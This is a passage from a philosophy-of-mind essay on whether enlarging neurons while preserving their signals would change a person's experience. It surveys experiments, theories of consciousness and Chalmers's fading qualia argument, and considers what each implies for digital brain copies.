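A better experiment would enlarge neurons without reducing their number. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is promising for this because its cells divide in a nearly fixed pattern and every normal adult of the same sex has the same set of neurons (302 in the usual, self-fertilising form). *An Emerging Animal Model for Querying the Role of Whole Genome Duplication* points out that tetraploid worms let researchers compare identical cells in genetically matched animals.

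Misare, Ampolini and colleagues (2023), in *The consequences of tetraploidy on Caenorhabditis elegans physiology and sensitivity to chemotherapeutics*, found that tetraploid worms averaged 1,433 µm in length, 28% longer than the diploid average of 1,119 µm. If every cell in a worm doubled in volume, and the worm kept the same number of cells and the same proportions, it would be 26% longer, since the cube root of 2 is 1.26. The measurement is therefore consistent with tetraploid worms having the same number of cells, but larger ones, though it doesn't prove that this happened in the nervous system. They studied growth, lifespan, reproduction and drug sensitivity, but not the worms' neurons or behaviour.

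An experimenter could first check that each neuron in the tetraploid worm is larger and still connects to the same partners. The experimenter could then use electrical recordings to measure how its responses differ from those of the matching diploid neuron. If signals faded too much, the experimenter could try to restore them by changing the number of ion channels, as the builder in the thought experiment may adjust the neurons.

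The experiment would then compare normal worms, worms with enlarged neurons, and worms with enlarged neurons and repaired signals. Each group should be tested on several tasks, such as backing away from a touch, following a smell and remembering which smell came with food, because a single task could miss a difference. The lobster muscle, for example, responded normally to single spikes but not to bursts. If the worms with enlarged neurons behaved oddly and repairing their signals made them behave normally, this would be good evidence that size had mattered only through its effect on signals.

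However, a tetraploid worm also has larger muscles, skin and gut. To rule out their effects, the experimenter would have to enlarge only the neurons. In frogs, one could graft the part of a triploid embryo that becomes the brain into a diploid embryo. Liu and colleagues propose such grafts to study what controls the brain's size, but they would also put larger neurons in a body with ordinary muscles. The grafted brain might still have fewer neurons, though.

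The experiment closest to the thought experiment would enlarge neurons after they had finished dividing and forming connections, so that the same animal could take the same tests before and after. Something similar happens naturally in adult fruit flies, where Nandakumar and colleagues report that some neurons copy their DNA again without dividing. DNA damage and oxidative stress make more cells do this. An experimenter would need a less harmful trigger, since the damage itself could alter how the neurons function, and researchers have linked similar copying in other animals to neurodegenerative disease.

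Even if a worm with enlarged neurons passed every test, its experience would remain unknown. Its neurons would have kept their function as far as anyone could measure, which is what step 1 requires. But someone who thinks experience depends on the strength of the brain's electric fields could accept every measurement and still deny that the worm's experience was unchanged. A failed test would not show that experience had changed either, because a triploid tadpole might startle faster without feeling anything different. Drawing a conclusion about experience from such results requires a theory of which physical facts experience depends on.

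## What theories of consciousness predict for an enlarged brain

A theory of consciousness ties experience to some property of the brain, such as how the brain shares information or the electric fields it produces. We can work out what the theory predicts for an enlarged brain by asking whether enlargement changes that property.

We can compare the theories by applying each one to the doubled brain from the original thought experiment and to a digital copy. The doubled brain's neurons are alive and fire the same spikes at the same times as the originals, and they would also have matched the originals if the person had seen or done something else. The digital copy is an ordinary computer that simulates the original brain and calculates the same spikes. The argument from neuron size extends a conclusion about the doubled brain to the digital copy, so it fails on any theory that implies different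 conclusions about the two.

### Theories about how the brain uses information

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988, and neuroscientists such as Stanislas Dehaene later refined it, according to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025). Many specialised processes in the brain, such as those that recognise faces or plan movements, can run without consciousness. On this theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared "workspace" that broadcasts it to the other processes. When you notice a friend in a crowd, for example, you can say her name, walk towards her and later remember seeing her.

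Doubling the size of the neurons doesn't affect the broadcast, because the broadcast consists of signals between neurons and those signals stay the same. Without the stipulation about timing, unmyelinated axons would deliver their spikes late, and a broadcast that depended on many signals arriving together might fail to spread. The theory would then predict a change in experience, but only because the larger size delayed the signals.

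*Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025) surveys what this and other theories imply for machines. According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious if the brain also represents itself as being in that state. According to attention schema theory, consciousness comes from the brain's model of how it controls its own attention. The doubled brain has the same representations and model, so these theories also predict no change.

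These theories apply to the digital copy only if we also assume that the right computation is enough for consciousness. Seth points out that many theories describe how consciousness works in creatures that already have it, without specifying what would be sufficient for it in anything else. A neuroscientist could believe that broadcasting separates conscious from unconscious processing in living brains and have no opinion about computers. Even when limited to living brains, the theory applies to the doubled brain, which is a living human brain with a working broadcast.

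Critics object that a broadcast explains why people can report and use information, but not why having it feels like anything. Block's nation could relay a message to all its citizens by radio, and Block would still doubt that the nation felt pain. Defenders can reply with experiments in which people look at the same faint picture many times but see it only on some trials. On those trials, activity spreads much more widely through the brain. But the experimenters rely on people's reports to sort the trials, so the extra activity might be needed for reporting rather than for seeing. This dispute matters for the digital copy, but much less for the doubled brain, because doubling leaves the signals involved in both seeing and reporting unchanged.

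### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT), developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, starts from experience and works back to what a physical system must be like to have it. *Consciousness* (2014) lists five features that every experience has, according to the theory: existence, composition, information, integration and exclusion. The theory's central quantity, Φ (phi), measures roughly how much the present state of the system as a whole constrains its past and future states, beyond what its parts do separately.

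Size itself doesn't affect Φ. Take two switches, each of which moves to whatever position the other was in a moment ago. To calculate Φ, you need a table of how likely the pair is to move from any combined state to any other. The table contains no lengths or weights, so two switches as big as houses have the same Φ as two tiny ones. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* reports the criticism that Φ is extremely difficult to calculate for complex systems, but we don't need its value to compare the two brains. If the doubled brain and the original have the same table, they have the same Φ.

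Getting exactly the same table is difficult because ion channels open and close at random. The doubled neuron has about four times as many channels, which halves the random variation relative to the total current. A neuron that used to respond to a weak input nine times out of ten might now respond nearly every time, so the builder would have to add back some of the noise.

The scale of description also matters in IIT because of the exclusion requirement. You can divide a brain into molecules, neurons or groups of neurons, and into moments of a millisecond or a second, but only the division with the most integrated information determines the experience. If that division is into whole neurons both before and after doubling, the experience doesn't change. But the branches of an enlarged dendrite can be more electrically isolated from one another, so a finer division might then have the most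 integrated information even though the spikes are the same. Nobody has established which division has the most in an ordinary human brain, so IIT predicts the same experience only if that division stays the same after enlargement.

IIT predicts much less consciousness for the digital copy. In a brain, one neuron acts on another through a synapse, but in the simulation both neurons are numbers in memory. A processor fetches the numbers, does some arithmetic and writes back the results, using the same circuits for every pair of neurons as it would for a weather forecast. IIT applies to these physical circuits, and *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that a computer would probably break down into many small causal parts whatever software it ran. *Consciousness* concludes that a computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain would experience "next to nothing".

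*What we are is more than what we do* allows that an artificial silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are if its physical parts affected each other much as neurons do. IIT can therefore be compatible with changes in a brain's size and material, and still imply that a conventional computer isn't conscious because of how its parts are connected.

*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) criticises this rejection of functionalism with an argument based on gradually replacing neurons. Another criticism, the unfolding argument, is about whether anyone could test the theory. For any network with feedback loops, an engineer could in principle build a network without loops that gives the same outputs over any limited period, by adding a new copy of each neuron for each step in time. According to IIT, this feedforward network has no consciousness at all. But it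 would answer every question as the original network does, so its answers couldn't tell us whether IIT was right about it.

*What we are is more than what we do* replies that two systems can do the same things and still differ in what they are, so we can't tell from behaviour alone whether a system is conscious. This keeps the theory consistent, but its supporters must then find their evidence in people whose reports we already trust, for example by comparing waking with deep sleep. The objection doesn't apply to the doubled brain, which keeps all its feedback loops.

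### How strongly neurons affect each other through electric fields

When current crosses a neuron's membrane, it also flows through the fluid outside and changes the voltage there. This can shift the voltage across the membranes of nearby neurons without any synapse, an effect called ephaptic coupling. If the effect is large, a brain that matches the original synapse by synapse could still produce different spikes.

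In *Ephaptic coupling of cortical neurons*, Anastassiou, Perin and colleagues (2011) measured this coupling in slices of rat cortex with up to 12 electrodes. They blocked the synapses with drugs and applied weak, oscillating fields. The fields changed the voltage at the cell body by less than 0.5 millivolts, far too little to make a resting neuron fire. But when the neurons were already firing, the fields shifted the timing of their spikes without changing how many there were. Shifting the timing took a field of about 0.7 millivolts per millimetre (mV/mm) at one cycle a second, and about 5.6 mV/mm at 30 cycles a second.

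These strengths are realistic. *Weak Sinusoidal Electric Fields Entrain Spontaneous Ca Transients in the Dendritic Tufts* cites fields of about 1 to 10 mV/mm in living brains, and *Realistic modeling of mesoscopic ephaptic coupling in the human brain* cites 0.5 mV/mm as the threshold for altering activity in cortical slices. *The goo that binds us*, which argues that fields matter to cognition and consciousness, reports models in which fields of 1 to 5 mV/mm shift the timing of a spike by one to three milliseconds. A shift that small would matter most to neurons that respond only when several signals arrive together.

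Fields may even carry activity across a cut. *A historical review of ephaptic field research* describes experiments in which slow waves crossed gaps of up to 400 micrometres in severed tissue, where no synapse could connect the two sides. The review calls this definitive proof, but the title of the experimenters' own paper, as listed in the references of Closer To Truth's *Ephaptic coupling*, refers only to a mechanism "consistent with" ephaptic coupling.

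In much of this work, the effects are clearest for slow rhythms. As *Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex* explains, a rhythm of at most one cycle a second dominates the cortex during deep sleep, when people often report no experience. Showing that fields can shift spikes therefore does not yet show that they produce consciousness.

Stronger effects occur where neurons share a tight space, and there a neuron's size can matter directly. A fruit fly's antenna has tiny hairs, most of which contain two smell neurons with no synapses between them. In *Asymmetric ephaptic inhibition between compartmentalized olfactory receptor neurons*, Zhang, Tsang and colleagues (2019) pushed one tungsten electrode through two neighbouring hairs to join their electric fields. Exciting a neuron in one hair then suppressed neurons in the other, and the effect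 stopped when they withdrew the electrode from one hair.

Within a single hair, the larger neuron usually dominates. In one type of hair, the large-spike neuron changed the shared voltage by up to about 23 millivolts, while its neighbour changed it by only about 10. Zhang and colleagues tested whether size could explain such differences by giving two model neurons the same odour receptor. The difference in size alone gave the larger neuron a greater effect on the shared voltage. *Olfactory receptor neurons are sensitive to stimulus onset asynchrony* fits this pattern, since one of its tests found an effect on the smaller neuron but not on the larger one.

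Doubling the size of both neurons would preserve their size ratio, so the larger one should still dominate, but doubling only one could reverse the relationship. Mammals also have tight spaces where this kind of coupling can matter. In the cerebellum, a cap-like structure confines currents around the place where certain large neurons start their spikes, which makes those neurons more sensitive to voltages outside them, according to *Annihilation of action potentials induces electrical coupling between neurons*. The importance of ephaptic coupling elsewhere in the brain is less clear, and *Extracellular stimulation and ephaptic coupling of neurons* (Jæger and Tveito, 2026) describes a long debate about it.

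### Electromagnetic fields in the doubled brain

Some theorists go further and hold that the brain's electromagnetic field is the physical basis of experience. Seth cites the version by the biologist Johnjoe McFadden. On such a theory, two brains with the same spikes can have different experiences, because a field depends on both the currents and the distances between them.

An original calculation shows that doubling the neurons' size doubles the voltage outside them but leaves the strength of the electric field unchanged. It assumes that the builder has repaired the doubled neurons so that the voltage across every patch of membrane matches the original at every moment. There is four times as much membrane, so four times as much current flows into the fluid outside. The voltage this produces is proportional to the current and to the fluid's resistivity, and inversely proportional to distance.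 With four times the current and twice the distance, the voltage doubles. The electric field is the change in voltage per millimetre, so its strength stays the same when the voltage and the distances both double.

That happens if the builder adds salt only to the fluid inside the cells. The repair described earlier adds salt on both sides of the membrane, which halves the resistivity outside and restores the original voltage there.

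| Property of the doubled brain | Ordinary fluid outside the cells | Saltier fluid outside the cells |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage outside the cells | Doubled | Same |
| Electric field strength | Same | Halved |
| Ephaptic effect on other neurons | About doubled | About the same |
| Magnetic field strength | Doubled | Doubled |

The saltier fluid is better for matching spikes, because it also restores the ephaptic effects. But no fluid can preserve both the voltages and the field strength, because the same voltage difference over twice the distance gives half the field.

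So a field theorist has to decide which feature of the field matters. If it's the pattern of high and low voltages across the brain, the doubled brain has the same pattern on a larger scale, and its experience should be the same. If it's the field's strength in volts per metre, the repaired brain's experience should change in some way. The digital copy lacks the required field on either version, because the shape of the electromagnetic fields that computer chips produce depends on the layout of their circuits and doesn't resemble the simulated brain's field.

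Electrical stimulation of the head is a problem for these theories. *A historical review of ephaptic field research* describes a study that used head models from 401 people and found that this stimulation creates fields about as strong as the brain's own. People who receive it usually stay awake and notice little more than tingling on the scalp. If the field were the experience, you might expect such a large addition to the field to transform what they experience.

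A field theorist can reply that the applied field varies smoothly across the head, so it shifts the brain's own field by a similar amount throughout a region and leaves the fine detail intact. This reply is reasonable only if the field's pattern is what matters, and a theory based on pattern gives no reason to think that larger neurons would change the mind. A theorist who thinks the field's strength matters still has to explain why the stimulation has so little effect.

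### Quantum theories

The best-known quantum theory of consciousness comes from the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff. They locate consciousness in quantum events inside microtubules, protein tubes that help give cells their shape. A neuron doubled in size would contain more of these tubes, each the usual width, so each quantum event could happen as before.

The number of molecules might matter, though, because in this theory a quantum state that involves more matter collapses sooner, and each collapse is a moment of experience. If eight times as many protein molecules took part, the collapse would come in about an eighth of the time, or about three milliseconds instead of 25. If the number stayed the same, nothing would change.

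A common objection is that a warm, wet brain disturbs quantum states too quickly for them to matter. Supporters reply that quantum effects play a part in other biological processes, and perhaps in anaesthesia. Seth observes that a quantum effect could be related to human consciousness without being required for consciousness in general. If consciousness does require quantum effects, an ordinary computer can't be conscious, though on some versions of the theory a quantum computer could be.

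### Godfrey-Smith on brain waves

Godfrey-Smith thinks that consciousness depends on a nervous system's network of synapses working together with its large-scale rhythmic activity, such as the brain waves that scalp electrodes can detect. These waves come largely from ion movements that are too weak to trigger a spike, so a brain could match every spike of the original and still have different waves.

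Some of his evidence comes from fruit flies. In one experiment, researchers showed flies a large object and a small one that flickered at different rates. Flies usually prefer larger objects, and their brain activity mostly followed the large one's flicker. When the researchers activated a reward circuit to make the small object more attractive, the flies were more likely to attend to it, and a faster brain rhythm (20 to 30 cycles a second) synchronized with its flicker. In earlier work, activity in this range had been much weaker when flies were in a sleep-like state.

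Godfrey-Smith also argues that these patterns fit what experience is like. At any moment, what you see, the position of your body and your mood combine into a single overall feeling. A widespread rhythm that all the senses can disturb would help explain this unity.

His view doesn't rule out larger neurons, but it requires the voltages between spikes to match as well as the spikes themselves. The saltier fluid would achieve this for a doubled brain. Even then, he would expect tiny differences in timing to make tiny differences to experience.

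A present-day computer running a simulation calculates the waves but doesn't produce them. Godfrey-Smith thinks a conscious machine would need brain-like physical patterns in its hardware, though it might not have to be alive or made of the same materials as an animal. He therefore objects to the digital copy mostly because of the kind of physical activity in it.

Block has challenged Godfrey-Smith to explain why flickering electric lights don't have obvious effects on experience, if brain rhythms matter so much and flicker can disturb them. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question. The fly experiments suggest a partial reply, since the faster rhythm synchronized with the object the fly attended to and not with whatever was flickering nearby. But this doesn't explain why people can attend to a flickering light and notice nothing odd.

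Block suggests that consciousness may depend on the constant switching between electrical signals within neurons and chemical signals between them. Neurons doubled in size but with ordinary synapses still do this, while a digital copy of the brain doesn't.

### Seth on living cells

Seth is a biological naturalist, but he doesn't think every living system must be conscious. He starts from the theory that the brain perceives by guessing what is causing its sensory signals and correcting those guesses. Some of these signals come from inside the body, and the brain uses its guesses about them to keep things such as heart rate and temperature within safe limits. Seth thinks emotions and the sense of being a self arise from this regulation.

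Seth then argues that the same need to stay alive extends to single cells, which continually rebuild their own parts and boundaries. For example, he cites evidence that some spikes protect neurons from a build-up of harmful oxygen compounds. If a neuron's signalling can't be clearly separated from the processes that keep it alive, it is harder to say that only the signalling matters.

Doubled neurons are alive and rebuild themselves, so biological naturalism gives no reason to think that experience would disappear. But the brain could still work differently in ways that a description of spikes leaves out. One of Seth's examples is nitric oxide, a signalling gas that passes freely through cell membranes. How far it spreads depends mainly on how fast it diffuses and how soon it breaks down, and doubling the neurons changes neither. The doubled brain has one-eighth as many neurons per cubic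 millimetre, so each release of gas would reach roughly an eighth as many cells. Signalling would therefore change unless the builder used a gas that lasted about four times as long.

Seth mainly disputes the idea that a digital copy of a brain would be conscious. Like Searle, he points out that a simulation doesn't usually produce the thing simulated. Someone who thinks experience is a computation won't accept this as an objection, because simulating a calculation does carry out the calculation. The point shows only that we have to argue for computationalism before relying on it.

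In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If a machine could regulate itself and rebuild its parts, those properties would give no reason to deny that it could be conscious. Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, expresses doubt that anyone can set convincing limits on what conscious beings could be made of, because very simple systems and hybrids of evolved and engineered materials have unexpected abilities.

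Seth can accept much of this. He doesn't require life to be carbon-based, and he allows that a machine might be conscious if it were alive in some relevant sense. But the more machines his view includes, the less it depends on biology and the more it resembles a demanding form of functionalism. His view still excludes the digital copy, which may simulate cells rebuilding themselves but doesn't rebuild itself.

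### Thagard on energy

Thagard argues in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* that real information processing depends on energy, and that energy depends on the material that supplies and uses it. He concludes that information processing depends on its material, so substrate independence is false.

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Thagard cites a 2020 estimate that an artificial neural network of the same size would need half a gigawatt on the computers of the time, as much as a nuclear power plant produces. He thinks speed and energy use matter because a system that runs too slowly, or needs more energy than it can get, can't do what a mind does in the real world.

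Larger neurons also use more energy. A doubled neuron has to pump about four times as many ions back across its membrane after each change in voltage. If all the brain's energy use grew by the same factor, the doubled brain would need about 80 watts. The brain normally uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so the person would have to eat roughly 60% more. By the same rule, a brain enlarged 5,000 times, to about 750 metres long, would use as much power as the computer in the 2020 estimate.

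It would be strange to conclude that the person with the 80-watt brain had a different mind just because she needed more food. Two lamps can give the same light and use different amounts of electricity. Thagard admits that his argument isn't strictly deductive, because "depends on" may not carry over from one premise to the next. He also allows that in special cases a change of material may cause no energy problem, but he argues that we can't take such cases for granted.

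This is a good reason to doubt that some systems could ever run a mind, but we stipulate that the doubled neurons do their work on time, so their high energy use isn't evidence of a different experience. Thagard also suggests that consciousness might depend on the particular kind of energy that brains use. The doubled brain still runs on glucose and oxygen, so this suggestion counts only against the digital copy.

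### Where the answers come apart

People can deny that the digital copy is conscious for different reasons. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) cites a *Nature* article by Seth, Block and Tononi, "Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be". Seth stresses life, Block has suggested that the mixture of electrical and chemical signals matters, and Tononi's theory is about physical cause and effect. A doubled brain could have all three properties.

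Several of these theories imply that the doubled brain would have the same mind but the digital copy would not, and none implies the reverse. If larger neurons changed the mind while every signal stayed the same, that would be strong evidence against functionalism. If they didn't change it, that would count against a few rival theories, such as a field theory based on field strength, but not against most of the others.

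| Theory or view | Doubled neurons with the same spikes | Digital copy |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace, higher-order and attention schema theories | Same experience | Same experience, if the right computation is enough |
| Integrated information theory | Same, if the neurons affect each other with the same probabilities and the same division into parts counts | Next to no experience |
| Field theory based on pattern | Same, if the voltages between spikes also match | Not the same experience, and perhaps none |
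| Field theory based on strength | Changed | Not the same experience, and perhaps none |
| Penrose and Hameroff's quantum theory | Changed if more molecules take part in each event | None on an ordinary computer |
| Godfrey-Smith's view | Nearly the same, if the brain waves also match | Probably none on present-day hardware |
| Seth's biological naturalism | No objection while the cells are alive | Probably none |
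| Thagard's energy argument | No objection, though the brain needs more energy | Doubtful |

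## From larger neurons to digital minds

Most theories of consciousness predict that the doubled brain would have the same experience, but they disagree about almost everything else, and any of them could be wrong. Someone who trusts none of them can still defend step 2, the claim that the mind would be unchanged, by imagining the brain being enlarged gradually and asking when the experience could have changed.

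Suppose a surgeon doubles the size of one neuron in the brain of a person who is looking at a red apple, and adjusts it so that it sends the same signals as before. The surgeon then does the same to a second neuron, and so on through all 85 billion. What she says about the apple never changes, because the signals to her mouth never change. If her experience is different at the end, it must have changed while she went on saying that the apple looked the same.

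A brain with only some of its neurons doubled in size is awkward to build, because the doubled neurons' branches reach twice as far and overshoot neighbours that are still their ordinary size. The surgeon could bridge the gaps with radio links, or enlarge all the neurons together in steps of 1%, which doubles the brain in 70 rounds.

Since the surgeon has guaranteed her reports, the argument needs a further premise about how wrong a person can be about her own experience.

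### Chalmers's fading qualia argument

Chalmers developed the best-known argument of this kind, which replaces neurons with silicon chips. Its target is the idea that a system could share your fine-grained functional organisation and yet have no experience. He accepts that such a system is conceivable, but thinks the laws of nature almost certainly rule it out. The argument assumes that one exists and draws out the consequences:

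1. A silicon robot has the same functional organisation as a conscious man, Dave, but no experience, because it is silicon.
2. A surgeon replaces Dave's neurons with chips one at a time. Each chip does its neuron's job, with converters that turn electrical and chemical signals into digital ones and back. Once two neighbouring neurons are both chips, they can connect directly.
3. When no neurons remain, Dave's brain is a copy of the robot's. His experience must have disappeared somewhere along the way.
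4. It disappeared either suddenly or gradually.
5. If it disappeared suddenly, replacing one neuron (or a few molecules inside it) switched off a vivid scene. Chalmers knows of no other law of nature with a jump like this.
6. If it faded, there was a halfway person, Joe. At a noisy basketball game, Joe sees pale pink and hears a distant rumble, but he describes bright red shirts and a roaring crowd, and believes what he says. Joe is rational and attentive, yet wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing.
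7. Both outcomes are very implausible, so the robot probably has experiences after all.

Searle suggests that the patient might notice. The patient would want to cry out that he was going blind, but would hear his own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers replies that the patient's brain could not support this thought, because his remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done anyway and nothing else in his head could produce the panic.

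Some people with brain damage are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers sets these cases aside because the patients' reasoning, unlike Joe's, is impaired. According to Mogensen, Block objects that the processes Joe uses to examine his own experience are malfunctioning badly, which sounds like an impairment. Calling Joe healthy because his functional organisation is normal assumes that only functional organisation matters. The objection is serious because our evidence that rational people judge their experiences accurately comes from people with ordinary brains, and anyone who already distrusts the robot's claim to be conscious needs some reason to trust Joe's.

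Sebastián and Martínez (2024), whose abstract appears on PhilArchive, question the premise about jumps. They point out that a small change in a cause can produce an abrupt change in its effect. Mogensen describes their example, in which the vividness of experience, H, changes over time according to the equation

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

where L reflects the number of active neurons. Vividness settles where the right-hand side is zero. At L = 0 it settles at 1, and as L falls to −0.25 it slides to about 0.71. Below that the only place it can settle is zero, so losing a few more neurons makes experience collapse. Mogensen replies that they give no reason to think vividness obeys this equation. Even if it did, H would pass through every value between 0.71 and zero on its way down, so there would be a faded state after all, though perhaps a brief one.

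### The same argument for size

Chalmers says his reasoning extends to systems that differ in size. Suppose the doubled brain has no experience. Then either experience vanished in a single round, perhaps when the enlargement went from 45% to 46%, or at some point the person saw pale pink and sincerely called it bright red.

The fading argument doesn't address the possibility that a doubled brain would have different experiences. That is a more realistic worry than its having no experience at all, which hardly anyone believes. If red had gradually turned into blue, the people in between could have had vivid purple experiences without being wrong about how vivid they were.

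Chalmers has a second argument for this, about "dancing qualia". If doubling the brain's size turned red into blue, then doubling some tenth of it must make a noticeable difference. The surgeon builds an enlarged copy of that tenth, connects it as a backup circuit and installs a switch. Each time the switch flips, the apple changes colour in the person's experience. She doesn't notice, even though she is staring at it, because her functional organisation is the same with either circuit. In 1995 Chalmers thought this was even harder to believe than fading. Mogensen reports that Chalmers now considers the fading argument the stronger of the two.

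The dancing argument doesn't rule out small differences in experience. Two shades of red can look different even though nine shades lie between them and no two neighbours can be told apart. If each tenth of the brain shifted the person's experience by one such step, she would notice nothing at any flip of the switch. Chalmers considers such slight shifts uninteresting, but they matter to size independence, the claim that the mind doesn't change at all. The gradual argument supports only the weaker claim that the mind doesn't change much.

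It also doesn't apply directly to a giant brain that runs slowly, because a slow circuit can't replace a fast one. Chalmers suggests speeding up the slow system first. Speed itself could still affect experience, but he finds that idea arbitrary.

### Mogensen's way out

Mogensen looks for a way the robot could lack experience without experience suddenly disappearing or fading during the replacement. A biological theorist might hold that Dave's experience of the game is identical to a certain pattern of activity across his whole brain. Replacing neurons with chips preserves the pattern, but it becomes less and less clear whether the thing that has the pattern is still a brain. "Brain" is a vague word, and no exact number of chips turns a brain into something else.

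Joe is then a borderline case. There is no fact about whether he has brain activity, so there is no fact about whether he has Dave's vivid experience. He definitely doesn't have a faded one, because that would require a different pattern. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace the bronze with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some stage there is no fact about whether it is still a bronze statue, but it is never a bronze statue of anyone else.

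Joe therefore doesn't break Chalmers's rule that rational, conscious beings are generally right about their experiences, because he isn't clearly a conscious being.

Some philosophers think that every vague word has an exact boundary that we can't discover. On their view, a single neuron makes the difference, and a vivid experience ends suddenly. Mogensen argues that this isn't as strange as it sounds. If someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" again and again with a lighter and lighter pencil, the writing fades, but the socks it describes stay bright yellow until there is no sentence left. Similarly, whatever carries an experience might degrade while the scene it presents stays vivid to the end.

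The reply also has to work for any order of replacement. If the surgeon replaces all the neurons that handle vision and no others, you might expect Joe to keep his hearing and smell but lose his visual experience without noticing, which is the kind of massive error that Chalmers finds incredible. To avoid this result, Mogensen needs a form of holism on which each part of an experience is conscious only because it belongs to the whole. Joe's visual experience then can't disappear while the rest remains.

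In an earlier working paper, Mogensen was confident that consciousness has vague boundaries but wavered on whether this holism was believable. Still, Chalmers can't easily attack the holism, because he accepts a version of it. Other critics reject it because they think activity in a small region at the back of the brain can produce a visual experience on its own. But such an experience might not reach the processes that make judgements and reports, so these critics also have reason to doubt that people always know what they are experiencing.

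Mogensen's reply is much weaker against the argument about size. However many neurons the surgeon doubles in size, they all remain neurons, so the brain never becomes a borderline case of a brain. Someone who thinks that experience requires a strong enough electric field could still use the reply, since "strong enough" is vague too, but most biological theorists can't. The gradual argument is therefore more convincing for larger neurons than for chips, because larger neurons are still biological.

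### Gold and clocks

Step 3 of the argument from neuron size claims that function alone determines the mind, because this best explains why size makes no difference. There is a reasonable case for this. It would be good to know why a physical property like size doesn't matter, and function gives a simple answer that also covers other cases. Chalmers points out that the molecules in your neurons constantly move and change while the neurons keep functioning. If such details affected experience, your experiences might be changing all the time without your noticing. He sees no principled place to draw a line between these changes and a change to silicon.

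The functional explanation also covers cases where size matters. In large crayfish, the giant neuron responds differently to a touch because signals fade differently along its dendrites. If size affects minds at all, it may do so only by changing signals, as this explanation predicts.

But a larger neuron also keeps its ions, membranes and metabolism. Someone who thinks the mind depends on these can explain just as easily why size doesn't matter, and why the movement of molecules doesn't either, since they are exchanged for others of the same kind.

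A mind might not depend on the size of its neurons but still depend on what they are made of. A gold ring made twice as large is still gold, and a clock made twice as large is still a clock. If both are copied in brass, the copy of the clock still works, but the copy of the ring isn't gold. We would have to change the brain's material, not just its size, to find out whether a mind is more like the clock or the gold.

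A functionalist can object that listing "ions, membranes and metabolism" doesn't explain why consciousness would need them. *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026) observes that it is often unclear which property of animals biological naturalists think computers lack, or why it matters. This is a fair reason to be less confident in biological naturalism, but it doesn't depend on the argument from larger neurons.

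### Block on roles and realisers

Block proposes a more specific rival to functionalism in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025) and discussed it in an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll (2026). He distinguishes a role, which is a pattern of causes and effects, from its realiser, the mechanism that carries it out. Addition, for example, is a role that electronic circuits, relays and gears can all realise. He used a similar distinction in *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness* (2001), where he wrote that functionalists identify consciousness with a role and physicalists identify it with whatever implements the role.

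A machine that performs the computations involved in reasoning is arguably reasoning, but a machine that simulates freezing doesn't freeze anything. Block thinks nobody knows whether consciousness is more like reasoning or freezing. He says we can only judge whether an unfamiliar being is conscious by extrapolating from ourselves, either from our computations or from the mechanisms that carry them out. He gives each option a probability of 50%.

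Block doesn't think the material itself matters. If neurons could work with different ions, and their mechanisms were similar enough, he would expect them to do just as well. So his view allows a change of size and some changes of material, but may still exclude a digital computer. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* attributes another intermediate position, "substrate flexibility", to Seth. A reasonable person can hold any of several positions between size independence and full substrate independence.

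The blog post *Does consciousness require biology?* criticises Block for not identifying the crucial mechanism. One of his candidates is chemical signalling between neurons, which lets them inhibit one another, but he admits that some electrical synapses do this too. The post also argues that every realiser has its own role at a finer level. An ion channel's role, for example, is to let certain ions through at certain voltages. If so, Block and the functionalists may disagree mainly about how much detail a copy must preserve. Block replies that if you keep moving to finer levels, you eventually reach something that isn't computation.

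Whoever is right about that, a neuron doubled in size keeps both the roles and the realisers. Both sides therefore expect a doubled brain to have the same mind, and learning that it does would do little to show which side is right. Suppose you start with Block's even odds and then somehow learn that a doubled brain has the same mind. If this was certain on the computational view and, to invent a figure, 95% likely on the view that mechanisms matter, Bayes's rule raises the probability of the computational view from 50% to only 51%. If you learned instead that a silicon copy is conscious, and this was certain on the computational view but only 10% likely on the mechanism view (also an invented figure), the probability would rise from 50% to 91%.

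### Saad on which biological claims matter

Saad's *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* (2024) is more systematic. He asks which claim about consciousness and biology would settle, as far as biology is concerned, whether a non-biological machine could be conscious.

The most familiar candidate is the claim that every experience is identical to a biological state. If this is true, there can be no conscious AI. But its being false wouldn't show that there can be one, because experience could depend on biology in other ways:

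- Experiences could be distinct from biological states but always arise from them.
- They could arise from a biological state together with something else, such as a relation between the brain and the things it perceives. Saad calls these "hybrid" views.
- They could arise from functional states that only living brains are able to produce. He calls these "tethering" views.

All of these imply what Saad calls the biological requirement, the claim that under our laws of nature, having an experience requires having a biological state. He recommends asking whether evidence bears on this requirement before treating it as evidence about machines.

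He finds substrate independence less useful for this purpose, because it could be false for reasons unrelated to biology. If we are living in a computer simulation, for example, our experiences might depend on the silicon that runs it, which is not a biological material.

The judgement about larger neurons fails Saad's test because a doubled brain still has biological states, so it meets the biological requirement as easily as an ordinary brain does. Saad makes a similar point about brain scans. Even if some neural state perfectly matched experience in every human, this wouldn't tell us whether the neural state or its function was responsible for the experience, because humans always have both, and so would anyone with larger neurons.

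### When a larger neuron has to be made of something else

A defender of the argument could reply that a large enough change in size requires a change in material. A neuron enlarged a thousandfold would need wire or artificial switches, since even saturated brine conducts too poorly. So if size never matters, a brain enlarged a thousandfold would have the same mind despite being partly metal, which means material doesn't matter either.

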